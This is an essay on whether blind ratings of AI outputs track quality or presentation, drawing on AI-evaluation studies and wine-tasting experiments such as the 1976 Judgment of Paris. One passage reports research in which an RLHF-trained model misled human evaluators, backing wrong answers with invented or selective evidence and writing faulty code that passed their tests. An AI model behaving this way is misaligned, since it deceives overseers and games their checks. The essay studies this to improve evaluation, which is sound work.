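# Whether blind human evaluation of AI outputs measures quality or style

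## Blind rating, quality and style

In a blind rating, someone judges a thing without knowing who or what produced it. AI developers and researchers use blind ratings to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with one another and with human writers. Usually the rater sees two unlabelled answers to the same question and picks the better one, which is called a pairwise comparison. A system's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins. A system may have a high win rate because its answers are better or because they look better.

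*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) found that crowd raters who didn't know the source of the answers rated long ones with serious factual errors above short, correct ones. The researchers had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve versions, some with planted errors and some cut short, then checked and edited the answers by hand. One answer with planted errors advised people under stress to drink ten cups of coffee a day. The long, wrong answers read smoothly, ran to about 100 words and contained around three serious factual errors, while the correct ones were half as long. The 377 crowd raters were paid online workers without special training in the subject. Their choices gave the long, wrong answers 1025 points and the short, correct ones 970 on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A second group of 20 people, who had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country,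 reversed the order, with 892 points for the long answers and 1029 for the short.

Quality here means how well an output serves its purpose, and the best evidence of it is a check that doesn't depend on the rater's impression. Style means how an output presents its content, through length, layout, tone and word choice. The line between the two depends on the task. A clear layout helps a nurse find a dosage, and word choice accounts for most of a poem's quality. For a factual question about stress, the distinction is clear enough to say that the crowd raters were judging style.

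### What blinding removes and what it leaves

Blinding raters to the source of an output removes the label effect, which is the change in a rating caused by what raters are told about the author. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) measured this effect in human readers and AI models, and it was about two and a half times as large in the models.

Blinding hides the name of an output's source, but raters still see everything else, especially its presentation. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators who scored model answers over three rounds tended to treat density and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. Blinding also does not give raters more competence or time, so they still miss the errors they would miss with the name shown.

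In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's work from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), without telling them which version had produced it. In RLHF, developers collect human ratings of a model's answers, fit a second model that predicts those ratings, and adjust the first model to raise the predicted ratings. Thirty-five readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, and they saw the model's choice and its argument. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it. The team already knew which answers and programs were correct. Groups of three to five people had settled the reading questions without a time limit, and a program counted as correct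 only if it passed a set of tests, 34 on average.

After the model was trained, the share of its programs that the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed. On the reading questions, when the training reward was modeled on human ratings of the same task, the readers accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. Their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The trained model supported its wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the students wrote.

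Both models were small (seven billion parameters each), and for the programming task the team designed the reward to mimic the few simple tests that students usually run, so the size of the effect is not a reliable guide to other systems. The comparison is still clean because the blinding and time limits were the same for both versions, and approval rose without any increase in correctness. The time limit was probably part of the problem, since the correct answers to the reading questions were also set by human readers.

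Raters can also sometimes tell from the text itself whether a person or an AI wrote it, in which case the rating is no longer blind. Most people do little better than guessing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants told AI-written self-presentations from human ones 50 to 52% of the time. Professionals do not do much better. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a test in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. People who write with language models every day can be far more accurate. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust...*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave 300 non-fiction articles to five such users, whose majority vote was wrong about one. A study that recruits experienced AI users may therefore have lost its blinding without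 anyone noticing, even if the same texts would be blind for other raters.

### Reliability, validity and agreement

Reliability is how consistently the same rater, or different raters, rate the same thing. Validity is how well a rating measures what the study sets out to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) explains the difference through two kinds of error. Random errors vary from one repetition to the next and lower reliability. Systematic errors shift every repetition in the same direction and lower validity. Raters can therefore agree with each other and still be wrong, like people reading a clock that runs ten minutes fast.

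Three parts of validity matter for blind ratings. Convergent validity concerns whether the ratings correlate with other measures of quality. Discriminant validity concerns whether they also reflect something else, such as response length. Predictive validity concerns whether they predict later outcomes.

Studies usually report reliability as agreement between raters. A plain percentage overstates it, because two people who guess will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

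kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) give a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians read 20 recordings of a baby's heart rate. Both call 6 abnormal and 11 normal, and they differ on 3, so they agree on 85%. One doctor calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. If each labelled recordings at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55, or 52%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), about 0.69.

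A widely used convention calls a kappa above 0.61 "substantial". Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, objects that this convention comes from behavioural science and has no special authority for AI evaluation. He also points out that Cohen's formula assumes the same two raters for every item, so panels with changing members need a related measure, such as Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Wu and Aji report a kappa of 0.08 between their crowd raters and their second group. By Caban's rule that figure is only approximate, because the crowd consisted of hundreds of workers who rated different items, but it strongly suggests that the two groups judged differently.

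High agreement would not have settled which group was right, because raters who make the same mistake also agree with one another. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd raters to mark errors in model outputs. The raters agreed fairly well on factual errors, at 0.64 on another chance-corrected measure. In a second round, the researchers instructed the models to answer either assertively or hesitantly, without telling the raters, and checked a sample of 300 outputs for each type of error themselves. The crowd raters found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the shortfall was larger when the answer was assertive. The researchers' own marks are not neutral evidence, as they admit, but this is the pattern one would expect if raters mistake a confident tone for knowledge.

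AI models can show the same thing when they act as judges. In Wu and Aji's experiment, the closest agreement, a kappa of 0.51, was between GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model. Both scored long answers with several minor errors above short, correct ones. That choice is defensible, because a fuller answer may be more useful despite a wrong number or an invented name. But the models' agreement doesn't help justify it, because, as Caban argues, judges who agree on a distorted signal are agreeing on the distortion.

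### Odds, odds ratios and the Bradley–Terry model

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A system that wins two thirds of its comparisons has odds of 2 to 1. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. *Statistics decrypted*, a guide for medical researchers, gives an example in which 20 of 100 smokers and 5 of 100 non-smokers develop lung cancer. The odds are 20/80 and 5/95, which gives an odds ratio of 4.75, although the smokers' risk is 4 times as high.

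The discrepancy between odds ratios and probability ratios matters more when the event is common. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* discusses a trial of subsidies for malaria tests, in which 73.8% of people with a fever took a test if it was subsidised and 51% if it was not. People were therefore 1.45 times as likely to take a subsidised test, but the odds were 2.7 times as high. Win rates mostly lie in this middle range, so an odds ratio of 2.7 between two groups of raters does not mean that one group chose the AI's text 2.7 times as often.

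Odds are also the basis of the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which turns a pile of pairwise results into one score per competitor. Each competitor gets a positive number for its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

probability that A beats B = a / (a + b)

and the odds are simply a to b. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. Rankings of chatbots commonly convert the strengths to the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points stands for odds of 10 to 1:

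lead in points = 400 × log₁₀(odds)

Odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a lead of about 120 points. The model also predicts results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A should beat C at 4 to 1, which is a win rate of 80% and a lead of about 240 points.

By the same formula, the crowd raters' 55-point preference for long, wrong answers in the opening example corresponds to an expected win rate of about 58%, counting a tie as half a win. The second group's 137-point preference in the other direction corresponds to about 69%. So the crowd raters' preference was slight and the second group's was clearer, though the latter is based on 200 comparisons spread over all twelve kinds of answer.

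A win adds the same amount to a system's score whether the rater chose the answer for its accuracy or its length. Style control is a statistical adjustment meant to separate these effects afterwards. It estimates how systems would rank if measured features of presentation were equal.

### Noise and shared bias

Adding raters is the usual remedy for unreliable ratings, but whether it works depends on the kind of error. Suppose two wines differ by 1 point in true quality, and each score is the wine's true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2, independent across wines and judges. The difference between one judge's two scores then has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8, which is much larger than the 1-point difference in quality. A single judge scores the better wine higher about 64% of the time. Averaging the scores of nine judges divides the standard deviation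 of the noise by three, and the better wine then gets the higher average about 86% of the time.

If the worse wine also has a style that every judge likes, worth 1.5 extra points, it now leads by half a point on average. A single judge prefers the better wine about 43% of the time, a panel of nine about 30%, and a panel of a hundred about 4%. Larger panels do worse because averaging reduces the noise that occasionally let the better wine win, but doesn't reduce the bias toward the style.

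The large panel would do very well on a test of reliability. Two separate panels of a hundred biased judges would name the same winner about 93% of the time, and it would nearly always be the wrong wine. Two panels of nine unbiased judges would agree only about 75% of the time. The large panel goes wrong because its judges share the bias. If half of them liked the style and half disliked it just as much, their preferences would cancel out in a large enough panel.

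### Ways of testing a blind rating

A bias that all raters share does not show up in their ratings, however many there are. Finding it takes an independent check, that is, evidence of quality from outside the rating. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, a study of legal work, warn that such checks have faults of their own. A strong brief can lose in court because the facts were bad, so a rating that fails to predict the verdict may still be a good rating of the brief. Researchers have several tests to choose from, and the first two bear on the rater's consistency and on the effect of names more than on quality itself:

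- Give a rater the same thing twice, unannounced, and compare the two ratings.
- Keep the thing the same and change what raters hear about its author.
- Compare the ratings with results on tasks that have a correct answer.
- Plant a known difference in quality and see whether raters find it.
- Put the same outputs before raters who know more or have more time.
- Wait for a later outcome, such as the results of a research idea once someone has carried it out.

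## The Paris wine tasting of 1976

On 24 May 1976, nine French experts in a Paris hotel tasted ten white wines and ten reds without seeing the labels. A California wine received the highest total score in each group. France was reputed to make the world's best wine, and the tasting became famous as the Judgment of Paris. The judges' scores for the reds survive, so anyone can recalculate the totals.

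### How Spurrier ran the tasting

Steven Spurrier, an Englishman, owned a wine shop in Paris and ran a wine school with Patricia Gallagher, an American. They wanted French tasters to notice what small California wineries were making. In *The Judgment of Paris*, Spurrier (2016) recalls deciding to hide the labels only about a week before the tasting. He believed that eight of the nine judges had never tasted California wine, and he feared they would not take it seriously if they knew what it was. He then added well-known French wines from his shop for comparison.

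The judges were expert raters. They included Odette Kahn, editor of *La Revue du vin de France*, Aubert de Villaine, co-owner of the Domaine de la Romanée-Conti in Burgundy, and Christian Vannequé, head sommelier of the restaurant La Tour d'Argent. They tasted six California Chardonnays alongside four white Burgundies, and six California Cabernet Sauvignons alongside four red Bordeaux. They knew that the line-up included wines from both countries.

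Spurrier had drawn the pouring order out of a hat the day before. The judges marked each wine out of 20, using whatever criteria they liked, and Spurrier added up the marks. He and Gallagher also scored the wines, but left their marks out of the official result.

Among the whites, Chateau Montelena from California came first with 132 points out of a possible 180, followed by Meursault-Charmes, a Burgundy, with 126.5. Two more Californian wines, Chalone (121) and Spring Mountain (104), came next, followed by Beaune Clos des Mouches (101), Freemark Abbey (100), Bâtard-Montrachet (94), Puligny-Montrachet (89), Veedercrest (88) and David Bruce (42). Richard Ballantyne, who holds the Master of Wine title, rechecked the published white totals in 2026 and found errors in the addition. By his count, Montelena and the Meursault tied. Montelena still has the better claim to first place, since by Spurrier's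 account six judges gave it their top mark and the other three preferred Chalone.

*Tracking the wines of the Judgment of Paris over time* (Gergaud, Ginsburgh and Moreno-Ternero, 2022) reprints all eleven scorecards for the reds. The table below gives the official points and two rank totals. A rank total is the sum of a wine's places on each judge's card, so lower is better. Wines that a judge marked equally share the average of their places.

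| Red wine | Origin | Points, 9 judges | Rank total, 9 judges | Rank total, 11 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag's Leap 1973 | California | 127.5 | 32.5 | 41 |
| Mouton-Rothschild 1970 | France | 126 | 37 | 43 |
| Haut-Brion 1970 | France | 125.5 | 30 | 49 |
| Montrose 1970 | France | 122 | 33 | 41.5 |
| Ridge Monte Bello 1971 | California | 103.5 | 50.5 | 55 |
| Léoville-Las Cases 1971 | France | 97 | 59.5 | 72.5 |
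| Mayacamas 1971 | California | 89.5 | 58.5 | 77.5 |
| Clos du Val 1972 | California | 87.5 | 63.5 | 79.5 |
| Heitz Martha's Vineyard 1970 | California | 84.5 | 63.5 | 70 |
| Freemark Abbey 1969 | California | 78 | 67 | 76 |

### Adding points and adding ranks

Stag's Leap won by 1.5 points. Gergaud and colleagues note that it would have tied with Mouton if Vannequé had given it 15 instead of 16.5.

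Adding points gives more influence to judges who spread their marks widely. Kahn's marks ran from 2 to 15, while those of the chef Raymond Oliver ran from 8 to 14. In 1999 two Princeton economists, Ashenfelter and Quandt, in *Analyzing a wine tasting statistically*, replaced the marks with ranks so that every judge counted equally. Stag's Leap stayed first. But they used all eleven cards, as George Taber, the only journalist at the tasting, points out in his history of it, *Judgment of Paris*. On the nine official cards, adding ranks makes Haut-Brion the winner. The marks of the two leading wines show why, with each wine's place on the judge's card in brackets:

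| Judge | Stag's Leap | Haut-Brion |
|---|---|---|
| Brejoux | 14 (3.5) | 17 (1) |
| de Villaine | 15 (2.5) | 15 (2.5) |
| Dovaz | 10 (8.5) | 12 (3.5) |
| Vrinat | 14 (3.5) | 15 (1.5) |
| Kahn | 15 (1) | 12 (4.5) |
| Dubois-Millot | 16 (2.5) | 13.5 (4) |
| Oliver | 14 (2) | 10 (8) |
| Vannequé | 16.5 (2.5) | 17 (1) |
| Tari | 13 (6.5) | 14 (4) |
| Total | 127.5 (32.5) | 125.5 (30) |

Five judges preferred Haut-Brion, three preferred Stag's Leap and one scored them equally. Stag's Leap had the higher point total because its three supporters preferred it by wider margins. Converting the scores to ranks changes the size of those margins. Michel Dovaz gave seven of the ten wines between 10 and 12 points, so his 2-point preference for Haut-Brion became a gap of five places. Claude Dubois-Millot's 2.5-point preference for Stag's Leap became a gap of only one and a half places.

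Points show how strongly a judge preferred one wine only if a point means the same to every judge, which is unlikely when the judges choose their own criteria. Ranks treat the judges equally, but they turn even an arbitrary half-point difference into a whole place. The result also depends on which judges are counted. Spurrier gave Haut-Brion 8, his lowest mark, and Gallagher gave it 12, so including their scores drops the wine from first to fourth on ranks.

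### How much of the result was chance

Kendall's W measures how far several judges agree when they rank the same things. It is 1 if they all give the same order and 0 if every wine ends up with the same rank total. For m judges and n wines,

W = 12S / (m² × (n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared distances between the rank totals and their average. For the nine official cards the average total is 49.5 and S is 1,978, so W is 12 × 1,978 / (81 × 990), or about 0.30. With all eleven cards it falls to about 0.23. These values are low, but nine judges who ranked the wines at random would reach 0.30 less than once in 200 tastings. The judges agreed mostly on which wines belonged at the top. Four wines have rank totals between 30 and 37, and the next has 50.5.

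The judges did not agree on the order within that group. If m judges rank n wines at random, the difference between two wines' totals has a standard deviation of √(m × n × (n + 1) / 6), which is about 12.8 here. Two totals therefore have to be about 25 apart to differ significantly at the usual 5% level. Haut-Brion leads Stag's Leap by 2.5, Mouton by 7 and fifth-placed Ridge by only 20.5. This threshold is lenient, because ten wines make 45 pairs and a few of those will differ by 25 through luck alone.

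The points support the same conclusion. In the order of the table above, the judges' scores for Stag's Leap minus their scores for Mouton were −2, 1, −5, 0, 3, 0, 2, 0.5 and 2 points. The average difference is 0.17, with a standard error of 0.81. Other panels of nine similar judges would put Mouton ahead almost as often as Stag's Leap. Stag's Leap's lead over Freemark Abbey, which came last, averages 5.5 points with a standard error of 1.7, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

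Ashenfelter and Quandt likewise concluded that only the first two wines and the last one in their ranking stood apart from the rest. Taber also reports an analysis by the British statistician Dennis Lindley, who called first place a dead heat between Stag's Leap and Mouton. Although a California wine won, Lindley found that the French reds scored an average of 2.0 points higher than the California ones. The gap is 2.5 points on the official cards alone. Six of the ten wines were from California, so a California wine would have come first 60% of the time if all ten had been equally good.

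More judges would not have fixed every flaw in the tasting. Kahn complained afterwards that the successful California wines always followed poor ones, which made them taste better. Taber answers that the order was random. A random order rules out deliberate favoritism, but all nine judges tasted the wines in the same order, so a wine that followed a bad one had the same advantage with every judge. A separate order for each judge would have spread that advantage across the wines. No judge tasted the same wine twice, so there is no way to tell from the scorecards whether a judge would have given a wine the same score again, which later researchers tested directly.

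### Guessing the country

Spurrier had hidden the labels, and the judges tried to identify the wines. Taber's report in Time's *Modern Living* section describes Oliver sipping a Napa Valley Chardonnay and announcing that he was back in France. Another judge declared the Bâtard-Montrachet, one of the grandest Burgundies on the table, "definitely California" because it had no nose, meaning little smell. Taber knew which wines were in the glasses, and according to KQED, the San Francisco broadcaster, this was when he realised he might have a story. *The Judgement of Paris 50 years on* (Jeffreys, 2026) quotes Dubois-Millot admitting that the judges had mistaken California wines for French ones and vice versa.

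Time also reports that some judges immediately recognized where some of the wines came from. But even judges who had spent their careers on French wine could not do so reliably. The remark about the Bâtard-Montrachet suggests that a guessed label can influence a judge much as a printed one does. The judge thought the wine had a fault and took this as proof that it was foreign.

The effect of the judges' prejudice depends on how often they guess a wine's origin correctly. If they are wrong about as often as they are right, the prejudice affects both countries' wines and mostly adds noise, but if they guess well, the blinding has failed and their prejudice again favors one country. The blinding may have come closer to failing for the reds than for the whites. Spurrier announced the white results while the reds were being poured, and had the impression that the judges then became more protective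 of France. Jeffreys, drawing on Taber, writes that the judges identified the reds more accurately and severely marked down those they took for Californian.

The nine judges scored California reds below 10 in 22 of 54 marks, and Bordeaux in 1 of 36. They may have marked down wines they recognised as Californian, or several of the California wines may have been worse. Separating the two explanations would require a written guess from each judge about each wine's origin. Kahn gave her two highest marks to Stag's Leap and Mayacamas, and her two lowest, both 2 out of 20, to Heitz and Clos du Val. All four are Californian, so if she was marking down California wines, she failed to recognise the first two.

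The tasting was difficult partly because the wines resembled one another. Spurrier chose Léoville-Las Cases because he thought it similar in style to Ridge. Kahn later called the test false because California wines were becoming too much like French ones. This is a weak defence of French superiority, since it implies that the imitation was good enough to confuse the panel. It would be stronger if the resemblance were only temporary.

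### Whether the Bordeaux needed more time

That was the main French objection. Bordeaux of this class can be hard and closed when young and may need decades to develop, while a California Cabernet could be attractive early and then fade. Frank Prial of the *New York Times* thought it unfair to set an early-maturing Stag's Leap against a Mouton that might reach its peak in twenty years. On this view, the judges had rated a style, early drinkability, and missed the quality the Bordeaux would develop later. If the objection is right, the Bordeaux should overtake the California wines with age.

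The first re-tasting, in San Francisco in January 1978, came too early to test it. Ninety-nine tasters, most of them American, put Stag's Leap first and Mouton fourth. Later panels tasted the same reds at 10, 30 and 50 years after Paris, with these placings:

| Red wine | Paris 1976 | *Wine Spectator* 1986 | New York 1986 | London and Napa 2006 | San Francisco 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag's Leap | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
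| Mouton-Rothschild | 2 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Haut-Brion | 3 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Montrose | 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Ridge Monte Bello | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Léoville-Las Cases | 6 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Mayacamas | 7 | 2 | 8 | 3 (tie) | 4 |
| Clos du Val | 8 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Heitz | 9 | 1 | 7 | 3 (tie) | 1 |
| Freemark Abbey | 10 | 9 | absent | 10 | 9 |

The prediction failed at the thirtieth-anniversary tasting, which is the best test because Spurrier ran it with nine judges in London and nine in Napa. Decanter's *30 years on* gives rank totals of 61 for Ridge, 79 for Stag's Leap, 86 each for Heitz and Mayacamas, 92 for Clos du Val and 93 for Mouton. In Paris the French reds had an average rank of 4.4 and the California reds 6.2. In 2006 the French average was 6.2 and the Californian 5.0. Decanter's *California trounces France 30 years on* (2006) reports that the tasters found more life left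 in the California wines.

California took the first five places, but the marks still show a weaker lead than that headline suggests. With 18 judges, two wines need to be about 36 points apart to meet the same standard as before, and Ridge led Mouton by 32. Clos du Val beat Mouton to fifth place by a single point. The average California wine finished two places above the average French one in Napa, but only about a third of a place above it in London, where Mouton came second. The 1986 panels were entirely American. People used to California wine may like its style, which would raise its totals just as better ageing would.

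Ridge did better in the re-tastings than the winner did. It finished in the top three every time, although the Paris panel had placed it fifth. Haut-Brion, which won in Paris if the official ranks are added up, never again placed higher than eighth. Differences between individual bottles may explain some of this, since storage and corks make old bottles of the same wine vary.

Spurrier also held a tasting in London in 2006 of younger wines, mostly from the 2000 vintage, and the tasters voted heavily for Bordeaux. This time they knew where the wines came from, so the labels could explain the result. Spurrier instead attributed it to California having become somewhat complacent by the early 2000s, as he thought France had been in the early 1970s.

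### Other panels, and New Jersey

California Chardonnay had beaten white Burgundy in America before. Prial mentioned a New York tasting held only six months before the one in Paris. Defenders of the French wines had dismissed that result, arguing that the American tasters were biased and that the French bottles had suffered on the journey. In Paris, the judges were French and the California bottles were the ones that had travelled.

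In 1979 the French magazine *Gault-Millau* held a much larger event, the Wine Olympics, with 330 wines from 33 countries and 62 judges of ten nationalities. A California Chardonnay from Trefethen won its category, in which California wines took six of the top ten places. *Contre-degustation Olympiades du Vin According to Borda* (Hulkower, 2021) reanalyzes a follow-up tasting from 1980 by adding ranks instead of averaging points, and finds California Chardonnays in first, second and last place. The Paris result for Chardonnay therefore held up with other wines and judges.

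Taber, Ashenfelter and Quandt helped to organise a sequel at Princeton in June 2012, with New Jersey wines in place of Californian ones. Nine judges (six American, two French and one Belgian) tasted six New Jersey wines and four French ones in each colour. The French wines came from estates whose wines were in the 1976 tasting. Mouton won the reds with a rank total of 35, followed by Haut-Brion with 40 and a New Jersey blend from Heritage Vineyards with 40.5. Among the whites, Beaune Clos des Mouches had a total of 33.5 and a New Jersey Chardonnay from Unionville had 38.

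The New Jersey wine industry claimed a victory, but Quandt's analysis supported much less. Quandt found that the Clos des Mouches was better than the other whites and that a New Jersey Cabernet Franc, with a total of 73, was worse than the other reds. The remaining 18 wines were statistically indistinguishable within their groups.

Nine judges found no clear difference between Mouton and a New Jersey red, but this doesn't show that the wines were equal. The panel was the same size as in Paris, so the rank totals of two wines again had to differ by about 25 for the test to distinguish them. If the judges placed one wine two positions higher on average, the totals would differ by only 18, and the test would probably miss the difference. The result still falls short of what people expect of Mouton.

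### Reputation and quality after Paris

At the time of the Paris tasting, a Chicago shop sold the winning Stag's Leap for $7.49 and the Mouton for $25. The result also damaged many people's expectation that only France could make great wine. If that were true, a panel of French experts should have been able to taste the difference. They could not tell the best California red from three of the most admired wines in Bordeaux, and they were unsure which country some of the whites came from. A tie at the top would have supported the same conclusion.

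The wineries benefited quickly. A New York shop sold out of its Montelena and Freemark Abbey by noon on the day after Taber's article appeared, although Freemark Abbey had come last among the reds. Stag's Leap raised its price from $6.00 to $7.50 for the next vintage. The tasting's broader effect on the wine world is less clear. Jeffreys thinks California would have won acceptance anyway, and the wine writer Andy Neather argues that the event helped the winning producers at once but changed little else.

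Whether the tasting measured quality is harder to settle, because wine has no objectively correct ranking. The closest thing to an independent check is other people's ratings. Gergaud and colleagues collected critics' scores for the same ten labels over vintages from 1968 to 2021. After adjusting for the quality of each vintage in each region, they ranked Haut-Brion first and Stag's Leap eighth. Stag's Leap beat the California average in only one of 27 vintages. They conclude that either the judges overrated the winning 1973 Stag's Leap or it was an unusually good year for the winery. In re-tastings, the 1973 placed anywhere from first to seventh, which suggests it was a good wine that was lucky to win. The critics' scores are also an imperfect check, because critics often know which wine they are drinking.

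A reader commenting on Jeffreys's article says that French producers traditionally make wine to go with food. The reader adds that the tannin and acidity of French wine can be a drawback when people taste it alone, while a riper, smoother California wine stands out. If that is right, the wine that is better with dinner could lose a blind tasting, no matter how many experts took part.

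## Later tests with wine, cola and violins

### The same wine three times

Between 2005 and 2008, judges at the California State Fair wine competition scored some wines three times without knowing it. Robert Hodgson, a retired oceanographer who owned a small winery, arranged the test and published the results in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008). Each panel of four expert judges received a flight of 30 wines, with some glasses poured from the same bottle. Hodgson tested 65 to 70 judges a year.

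Only about a tenth of the judges kept their scores for a repeated wine within one medal category. Another tenth sometimes gave the same wine both a bronze and a gold. The judges as a whole were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. By Hodgson's analysis, only about half of the panels gave awards that depended solely on the wine.

Inconsistency limits how well a rating can track quality. If the errors in a judge's repeated scores are independent, then

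correlation of scores with true quality ≤ √(correlation between repeated scores)

If a judge's repeated scores correlate at 0.5, their correlation with quality can be at most about 0.71, no matter how good the judge's taste is. Averaging scores reduces this kind of error, but a panel of four only halves it.

In a second paper, from 2009, Hodgson compared the results of 13 American competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three of them, 47% won gold in at least one, and 84% of those wines won nothing in another. A producer who enters often enough will collect medals by luck. If five competitions each gave gold to one wine in ten at random, a wine entered in all five would have a 41% chance of winning at least one.

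Judges get tired over a flight of 30 wines and might be more consistent with a single glass at dinner, so the results apply more to competitions than to expert tasting in general. The judging is also not fully blind, because the fair's printed forms list each wine's grape variety, vintage, alcohol and residual sugar.

### The same wine at two prices

Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues changed what tasters expected without changing the wine. In *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness* (2008), they scanned the brains of 20 volunteers as they sipped wine. The volunteers believed they were tasting five wines, priced at $5, $10, $35, $45 and $90 a bottle, but there were only three. One, which actually cost $90, was presented once at that price and once at $10, and the volunteers liked it much better at $90. The medial orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region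 associated with pleasure, was also more active when they thought the wine was expensive. According to Caltech's *Wine Study Shows Price Influences Perception*, the volunteers liked the cheapest wine best when they later tasted the same samples without prices.

Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, stopped short of concluding that the price made the wine more enjoyable. He told Caltech that the brain activity was, strictly speaking, the only firm finding, although he found it hard to believe that the volunteers' experience hadn't changed. He also thought the effect made sense, because price usually does go with quality, and taking it into account may help the brain when information from the tongue is noisy.

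Two later experiments gave conflicting results on whether high prices raise ratings or low prices lower them. In *How context alters value*, Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017) repeated the scanner experiment with 30 people and added a blind tasting a week later as a baseline. The low price accounted for most of the effect, with identical wines averaging 4.19 at €3, 5.03 with no price and 5.21 at €18.

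Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues (2021), in *Price information influences the subjective experience of wine*, found the reverse with 140 visitors to a public evening at the University of Basel. Each visitor drank three Italian reds from six small glasses, three with a price and three without. Visitors liked the cheapest wine, which cost 10 Swiss francs, better when it was labelled 40. They liked the most expensive, which cost 65 francs, no less when it was labelled 16. The settings may explain the disagreement, since Schmidt's volunteers lay in a scanner and drank through a tube. In both studies the stated price changed the rating, which a blind tasting prevents.

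Blind tasters can still perceive real differences between wines. Without seeing any prices, the visitors in Basel found the more expensive wines more intense. Intensity is a property of the wine, but some people may not enjoy it.

### White wine dyed red

Hiding the label does not help if something else in view suggests the wrong answer. In *The Color of Odors* (Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu, 2001), the misleading cue was colour. The tasters were 54 undergraduates in oenology, the study of winemaking, and their task was to describe smells. The experiment therefore does not prove that experts can't tell red wine from white, as popular accounts often claim.

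In the first session, each student compared a white Bordeaux with a red one. The students listed words for the smells, either from a prepared list or of their own, and decided which wine showed each one more strongly. They gave words such as honey, grapefruit and pear to the white, and raspberry, cherry and pepper to the red. A week later they received their own lists again, in alphabetical order, along with two more glasses. Both held the white wine from the first session, but the researchers had dyed one of them red with grape pigment. The students gave most of their red-wine words to the dyed glass and dropped the white-wine words they had used for the same wine a week before.

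The method probably exaggerates the effect because students had to assign every word to one glass or the other. A student who smelled no raspberry in either still had to assign "raspberry" to one of them, and the red glass was the obvious choice. Twistel, Von Castell and Oberfeld-Twistel (2022), in *How to transform the odor of a white wine*, avoided this by asking people to rate the strength of each smell separately. People still rated red-wine aromas as stronger in the dyed white than in the undyed white.

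They also served the wines in black glasses, which hid the colour. People still found some red-wine aromas in the white wine, though fainter than in a real red. Twistel and colleagues suggest that the red colour draws attention to aromas that are already there. If so, the students made a milder mistake than imagining a smell, because they noticed the wrong part of a real one.

The dye may also have changed the wine slightly. The French team asked 50 other people to find the odd one out among three opaque glasses, some with dyed wine and some without. They were right in 120 of 300 trials, and the team concluded that the dye had no smell. But guessing would give about 100 correct answers, and would give 120 or more less than once in 100 such experiments. Still, such a faint difference would hardly explain why students switched from words like "pear" to words like "raspberry".

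Experience doesn't seem to protect tasters from the illusion. International Wine Challenge's *Fake rosé news* describes a 2019 study in which experienced tasters judged a white wine dyed pink to be more like a real rosé than like the undyed white.

In other tests by Morrot and colleagues, people who smelled a wine without seeing it named its colour correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Smell therefore gave the tasters useful information, and they did worse when they saw a false colour than when they saw none. A black glass solves this problem for wine by hiding the colour, but people can't read a chatbot's answer without seeing how long it is.

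### Trained and untrained drinkers

In *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008) tested whether people enjoy expensive wine more when they don't know the price. They collected 6,175 ratings from 506 volunteers at 17 American tastings. The 523 wines cost between $1.65 and $150. Neither the tasters nor the people pouring knew anything about a wine except its colour. Tasters rated each wine bad, okay, good or great, which the researchers scored from 1 to 4. About 12% of the tasters had some wine training, such as a sommelier course.

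The researchers fitted a separate line to each group, using the natural logarithm of the price so that a doubling counts the same at $5 as at $50:

untrained: rating = 2.337 − 0.048 × ln(price)

trained: rating = 1.889 + 0.090 × ln(price)

The lines predict that untrained drinkers will rate a $5 wine 2.26 and trained drinkers will rate it 2.03. For a $150 wine, the predictions are 2.10 for untrained drinkers and 2.34 for trained ones. The predicted ratings are equal at about $26. On a 100-point scale, a tenfold increase in price lowers the predicted rating by four points for untrained drinkers and raises it by seven for trained ones.

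The evidence that the two groups differ is fairly strong, but the evidence that trained drinkers prefer expensive wine is weaker, because the rise in their ratings with price is significant only at the 10% level. Both effects are also small compared with the differences between individual tasters. Price and training together account for about 0.5% of the variation in ratings, and allowing each taster a personal baseline raises that to 18%.

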